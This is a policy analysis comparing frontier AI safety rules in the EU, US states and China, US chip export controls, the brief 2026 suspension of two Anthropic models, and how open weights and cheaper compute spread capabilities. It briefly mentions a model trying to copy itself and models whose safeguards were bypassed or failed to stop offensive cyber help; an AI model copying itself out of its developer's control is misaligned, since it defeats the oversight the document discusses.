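Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI safety into a national statute for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later, but does not specifically require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million.

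Incident reporting follows the same division. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than those in Europe or the United States. The rules would apply if an AI agent brought down a Chinese network, but not if a developer discovered that its model had tried to copy itself.

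Chinese experts are asking for more than China's rules require. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and the ability to shut a system down. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme that produced it, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The document states that it does not represent any country's position, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists would accept than of what Beijing will require.

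### Open weights and unreleased models

None of the regimes described here prohibits developers from publishing a model's weights once the model crosses a particular capability threshold. California counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so an open-weight frontier model needs the same reports as any other frontier model. The EU's safety duties also cover open-weight models above its threshold. These duties could lead a company to keep its weights private, but the company makes the first judgement itself.

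China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, and publishing model weights does not clearly count as one. A company that runs a chatbot on those weights for Chinese users would be covered, whether or not it trained the model. The AI Safety Governance Framework warns that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them, but it does not restrict publication.

The Interim Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This explicit exclusion leaves less room for argument than the EU's mixed provisions on research. A Chinese developer could run a highly capable model internally without filing anything under these Measures. An American developer doing the same would have to give California a summary of any risk assessment if its model and revenue were large enough.

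The table compares the main rules. It leaves out voluntary agreements and export controls.

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China, whatever its training compute |
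| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, and wider harm to safety and rights | CBRN weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without oversight, and loss of control, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Chiefly prohibited content, discrimination and infringement of rights; extreme risks appear in guidance |
| Duties before release | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks and secure the weights | Publish a safety framework (from 2028 in Illinois) and summaries of risk assessments | Security assessment and filing if the service could influence public opinion |
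| Internal use | Disputed, and largely exempt if purely internal | The framework must cover it, with regular summaries to the state | Outside the generative AI rules |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 15 days in California and 72 hours in the others; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 1 to 4 hours for most operators after a serious cybersecurity incident; no deadline specific to dangerous model behaviour |
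| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Correction orders and suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

### Four common measures

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, the companies' Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses the risks of its models, and takes steps to reduce them. Caroli and Mehta call these measures an emerging global baseline.

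They do not think Europe exported it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations before the EU finished its law, and the states later copied that threshold. The same people also worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. A few companies lobbied on nearly all the drafts.

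This common history makes the agreement weaker evidence of a global consensus, because the nine documents shared many advisers and lobbyists and so are not independent judgements about what safety requires. The comparison also leaves out China, so any claim of a global consensus needs to be checked against Chinese law.

China's rules fit the minimum standard best on risk assessment. Providers of influential AI services open to the public must assess them before launch, and the regulator sees the results. The rules also fit on mitigation, since providers must filter prohibited material, block it when it appears and retrain the model if necessary. In both areas China is stricter about procedure than the American states, because a service that fails its assessment can't launch. But the mandatory tests deal mainly with content, so a developer could pass them without seriously evaluating its model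 for biological weapons or loss of control.

Chinese rules match the other two measures poorly. The authorities publish lists of services and algorithms that have completed filing, but providers give most of their safety evidence to the regulator and need not publish it. No Chinese rule requires a developer to write a framework for severe risks, though some Chinese organisations have done so. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks.

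All three regimes therefore require some developers to examine their systems for risks and act on what they find. They differ on how they define the risk, which developers they cover, and who should see the evidence. China could join a common minimum without a new kind of institution, because the Cyberspace Administration already reviews models before launch, but it would need to add tests for dangerous capabilities and extend them beyond public services. The American states' laws already cover the right dangers, but the states would need to give an authority the power to refuse a release.

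Even the measures that Western frameworks share may not achieve much, because requiring companies to publish and follow a framework does not make the framework good. CSIS cites a rating by the French organisation SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

### One model under three regimes

The differences are easier to see with a single model. Suppose that a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

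6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is 20% above the European threshold but uses only about an eighth of the compute needed to come under the American state laws.

If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission. It must also meet all the safety duties unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk.

In California, New York and Illinois, the company has no obligations for this model under the frontier rules. Revenue matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model or started to, so the rules don't apply even though this company's revenue is four times the threshold for a large developer. The model would pass 10²⁶ FLOP only if the company used a further 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, more than seven times the compute of the original training run. The 500-billion-parameter model that needed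 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also fall below the threshold.

California has a small exception. If the company has trained another model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the law protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including this one.

The three state laws thus apply to few models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. A company whose model falls between the two thresholds can have extensive safety duties in Europe and none in California.

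In China, a company's obligations depend on what it does with the model. If it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must complete the security assessment and filing, and the model must give acceptable answers to the test questions. If it uses the model only for its own research, or sells it only abroad, the Interim Measures do not apply. If it only publishes the weights, it probably does not have to file, though a Chinese company that builds a public service on them would.

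If the company's own tests showed that the model gives significant help with a biological weapon, European law would require it to assess and reduce that risk before selling the model there. The American state laws would not require it to act or tell anyone, though it could volunteer the model for testing by CAISI. Chinese regulators would expect a public chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but the generative AI rules would not stop the company from keeping the underlying model or publishing its weights.

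## Do export controls and technology coalitions keep dangerous capabilities from spreading?

A developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States can ignore most of the rules described so far, but it can't easily do without advanced chips, most of which depend on American technology at some stage. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to hold back Chinese AI, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports. Its controls can slow developers beyond the reach of foreign safety regulators. But they restrict who gets computing power and do little to limit what anyone builds with it.

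### Renting chips abroad

The early controls covered shipments, so a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips but appeared free to rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China fell, because their data centres sold the computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had supported this practice by advising companies that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

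The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power.

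A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted. The rule also covers an unrestricted customer, such as a Japanese company, that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

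The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Norway takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier files a report.

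Enforcement depends on customer checks. The supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This presumption discourages suppliers from remaining ignorant, although a well-prepared front company could still provide false papers.

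The rule adds a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight also describe a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's own summary does not mention this requirement. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the American export system.

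Chip factories now also need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the company that designed them (National Law Review, 2026). This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own designs manufactured abroad through an intermediary.

It is unclear whether BIS had the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS also claims that an older rule already prohibited supplying chips to data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim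 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable.

The administration seems divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

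### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates the H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This matches the figure of about 750 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch for it.

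Chips run well below their rated speed in training because they have to wait for data and for each other. An efficiency of 40% is a reasonable assumption, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on H100s. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days

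Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. For example, the same TPP allows twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training.

| Number format | Efficiency | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 16-bit | 30% | 514 days | 14.1 years |
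| 8-bit | 40% | 193 days | 5.3 years |

A Chinese company that rents computing capacity just below the BIS threshold could thus reach the European threshold for systemic risk in roughly six to 17 months, but reaching the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take impractically long. To do that in 100 days, it would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 39 times the number it can rent without triggering the rule. Dividing the work among several sites would not avoid the rule, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload.

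The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct the largest training runs, but it is less of an obstacle to models that need less compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with earlier American limits. About 760 chips of similar speed could repeat that run in five months. V3 is old by 2026 standards, but it was among the strongest open-weight models when it appeared, and developers have since found ways to get more from the same compute.

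A company could also use 760 chips to run or fine-tune an existing model. If the danger comes from many copies of a model searching for software flaws, it depends on the computing power available to run them, and a threshold that looks strict for training may still allow a company to run many copies.

### The lost control on weights

The November rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with the easiest terms for close allies and the strictest for countries under arms embargoes. Companies and friendly governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but much of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026.

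The part of the rule most relevant to dangerous capabilities was a control on model weights, entry 4E091 on the American control list. It would have covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with an exception for many transfers by companies from the United States and allied countries. A companion provision would have extended the control to some weights that foreign developers produced with American chips. Holland & Knight notes that both provisions are now gone.

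The control on model weights was closer to nonproliferation than chip restrictions are, because the weights of a frontier model contain any dangerous capabilities it has, including those the developer missed, while the same chip can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Licensing would also have let officials ask how well the foreign recipient protected the weights from theft.

The loss of 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, has limited significance. No one ever had to comply with it, and its compute threshold would have covered very few models. It excluded open-weight models, so it would not have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous one. But the control list now has no entry for weights, so an American company can generally copy a closed frontier model to a server in a friendly country without a licence, unless another control applies to the recipient or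 the intended use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States can still restrict foreign access to a model without a standing rule on weights, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse for cyberattack, and had offered a smaller group Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for everyone.

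Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of an export control order that applied only to the company and those two models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export powers to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had often sent such letters to chip companies. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, this one cited powers over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on military and intelligence users.

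Lawyers disagree about whether those powers extend to a chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawfare calls the rule a "facially plausible" basis for the order. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the rule fits badly. The letter restricted the models themselves, while a user receives only their answers, and BIS has held that potential access to technology does not count as its release.

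The order was also nearly impossible to apply only to the users it covered. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a cloud service does not normally ask for a user's nationality, that users can disguise their location, and that an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that listed organisations and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

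The government has not published its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, so its account doesn't settle whether the order was justified.

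The case shows that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours if the developer is in its territory. No European or state regulator has acted that fast. But Commerce named no capability threshold, so other developers could not tell what would bring a similar order, and foreign governments had no standard to copy. Nationality was also a strange test for a safety measure, because the order's terms could have let an American criminal keep using the model while barring a British government tester.

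### China's export controls

China restricts technology exports too. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and the government keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to the licence-only part of that catalogue, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis and some speech and language interfaces. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, whose value depends heavily on its recommendation algorithm.

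In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. It copied the American practice of regulating products made abroad, covering some with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value. It would review licence applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The next month, China suspended the controls until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Washington.

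The catalogue's AI entries protect commercially valuable technology, and the rare-earth controls give China something to bargain with. Neither restricts transfers based on whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Each government can therefore cite the other's controls as evidence that security is a pretext for economic rivalry.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

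Export controls work better when several supplier countries apply them together. If Japan and the Netherlands sold China the chipmaking machines that the United States withheld, American controls would mostly hurt American companies. Pax Silica is a US attempt to organise such partners in a looser group covering the whole supply chain, from minerals to data centres.

The United States launched the technology coalition Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel (VOA, 2026). An early list of members in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. India signed the coalition's declaration in February 2026 (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026), and the EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By then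 the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also records the criticism that the coalition is non-binding and unfocused.

Pax Silica has grown, but it has not become a safety agreement. At the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". A government could sign a statement like this and still require tests for dangerous capabilities, but the wording gives it no reason to do so.

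On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced a narrower agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU did not sign, although it had joined Pax Silica.

The declaration covers sensitive technology, which includes software, materials, components and knowledge as well as finished goods, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and computer networks. The signatories promise to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could create significant national security risks. Based on VOA's account, they promise to protect technology from outsiders but accept no duty to evaluate a model, no capability threshold and no limit on what their own companies may build or release.

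Protecting models from theft would still help a global minimum standard, because a thief could remove the developer's safeguards. The definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to cover model weights, and joint investigations could make theft harder. But the declaration deals only with theft, and a recklessly released model can do as much harm as a stolen one.

Joining a coalition doesn't guarantee that the United States will trust a country with advanced chips, either. Singapore signed the declaration in the same week that BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips there. The US government evidently wants Singapore as a partner but is not confident that the chips will stay in Singapore's data centres.

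Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain in the name of security.

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in the city. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. As China presented it in 2025, the organisation would help countries coordinate their rules and give developing countries better access to AI. This is attractive to governments left out of Pax Silica, the American coalition. But like Pax Silica, the proposal included no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no inspectors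 to enforce one.

### Time and leverage

Supporters of export controls argue that access to compute can be restricted because frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, a few companies make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. If controls delay a rival's most capable model by a year, defenders have a year to repair the software flaws that such a model could find. The delay also helps if no one has yet worked out how to keep the next generation of models under human control.

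Export controls can also produce records of a kind that few safety laws do. A regulator looking for hidden training runs would need to know where the chips are and who uses them, and the November rule requires suppliers and data centres to collect part of that information. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The more ambitious claim is that access to chips gives the United States leverage over safety. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), illustrates how this could work. Under the rule, BIS reviews sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The chips include Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H100 but less capable than Nvidia's best. The text in the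 Federal Register (2026) sets conditions, including that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States and that the recipient screen remote users.

BIS could add a condition that the recipient test whether its models can help with biological weapons, or protect the models' weights. But the published conditions deal with American supply, chip security and who uses the chips. Washington may have leverage over Chinese developers' safety practices, but it has not used that leverage in this rule.

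That leverage also depends on Chinese companies wanting the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own range of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was "probably many years behind". Bessent's department had just written the stricter rule, so he had an incentive to describe China as dependent and outmatched. The low number of orders is better evidence than his estimate of the gap, but it could have several causes, such as pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese products or access to foreign chips by other routes.

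Smuggling is one such route. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well the controls work. But if the median is roughly right and most of the chips were comparable to H100s, smugglers moved more than 180 times the computing power that a company can now rent at one site without a licence.

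Chinese models' progress also weakens the claim that controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. DeepSeek's V3 performed nearly as well as leading American models, even with the modified H800s. Controls may still have held DeepSeek back, since it would probably have done better with 20,000 chips than with 2,000. But Bessent said in the same interview that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a long delay in chips has not delayed harmful uses by as much.

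Critics also argue that the controls undermine themselves. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips and Beijing another reason to subsidise them. Once those chips are good enough, the United States will lose its leverage. However, China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have pursued one without the controls. It is unclear how much the controls speed up that effort, and low H200 orders are consistent with either view.

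The controls create a more immediate problem for joint safety rules. A global minimum would require developers to reveal large training runs to someone outside the company. A Chinese developer that did so honestly might expose its use of a rented foreign data centre or smuggled chips, and lose access to them. As long as disclosure can trigger a trade penalty, Chinese companies have good reason to hide the runs that safety inspectors would most need to see. Inspectors could promise to keep information about chips confidential, but the Chinese government would have to believe that the US government would not obtain it.

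Rivalry over chips has not prevented all agreement. In the same week that the remote-access rule took effect, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain involved in military decisions that use AI. But that was a statement of principle, and neither side has to let inspectors into its data centres to honour it.

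## Can regional rules hold once a model is copied, released or cheaply rebuilt?

Safety laws and export controls act on companies, data centres and chips, which are hard to hide or move. A model's weights are easier to move because they are only a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A capability can spread beyond the region that regulated it when its developer publishes the weights, when someone steals or imitates the model, or when another developer builds an equivalent for a fraction of the original cost. Regional rules can delay this spread but can't reverse it.

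### Release, theft and imitation

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way for it to spread beyond the reach of regional rules, and no European, American or Chinese rule forbids publishing the weights of models above a set capability threshold. Users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and the developer can't take the file back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open models.

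Chip controls offer little protection once a model has been copied or released, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. A group that could never have trained the model can therefore use it as soon as it has the file.

Someone who steals a model gains the same freedom and may keep the theft secret. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. European and Californian rules on protecting weights address this risk, but they can't help once the weights are stolen. Barnett argues that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had.

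Imitation is probably harder to prevent. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires only a customer's access, not the weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the savings may differ at the frontier. In January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models catch up.

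A model can't be stolen or imitated until it exists, so a rule that delays the first model with some capability also delays its copies, including those in regions where the rule doesn't apply.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

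score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This let them compare models that nobody had run on the same tests, but it reduced all of a model's skills to a single number.

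Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled datasets. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the gap grew to six months.

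The true gap may be larger still. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting could explain some of that difference, because private testers often use outside companies to run the open models.

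In July 2026, AISI tested only cyberattack capabilities. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older.

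AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, because on the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It has few simulated networks and treats results from them as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the lag may be different for biological weapons.

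The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all older than Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. AISI does not predict when open models will match that jump. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. The gap may have widened again, though the tests differ too much to be sure.

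A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. A hospital's risk depends more on whether a freely available model can break into its network than on how many months that model is behind the best one.

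### The decay of a compute threshold

Rebuilding a capability gets cheaper because developers find better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ rᵗ

time for a tenfold drop = log 10 ÷ log r

Published estimates of r include 3, 6 and 16. The table applies them to a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

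| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold drop | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

At all three rates, a developer could build the model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, within about two years. At the fastest rate, after three years it would need less than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold the AI Office uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. This fall in required compute also weakens export controls, because a Chinese company that rents chips abroad just below the American licensing threshold would eventually be able to build a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

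*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the compute needed, this makes training 3.9 times cheaper each year, so the cost falls tenfold in about 1.7 years.

Epoch's data suggest that the European compute threshold has already become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The model scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and used about 11 times the compute. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from 2023, scored 126 and used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a rule based only on compute, GPT-4 would be presumed to pose systemic risk and the much stronger Kimi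 K2.5 would not, though the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

These comparisons are rough. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. If a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one, such estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes the new model look more efficient than it is.

### Why the estimates differ

The three estimates measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it leaves out gains from later stages, such as training models to reason at length. The figure of 6 comes from their later work on combined benchmarks, which captures some of those gains.

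The figure of 16 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, the paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 each year, while a weighted average gives about 60. The paper deliberately measures catching up, so its figures include reductions in compute from imitating existing models. That makes it the most relevant of the three to how a capability spreads, but less useful for judging how quickly the frontier advances.

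The measure is also noisy, with the yearly fall ranging from about 2 times to almost 30,000 times across levels of capability. A critic of the full post on the forum LessWrong suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. When the analysis excluded them, the average yearly fall dropped to 44 times but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Newer models may still do well on public benchmarks partly because developers trained them for those tests, which remains a problem for the measure.

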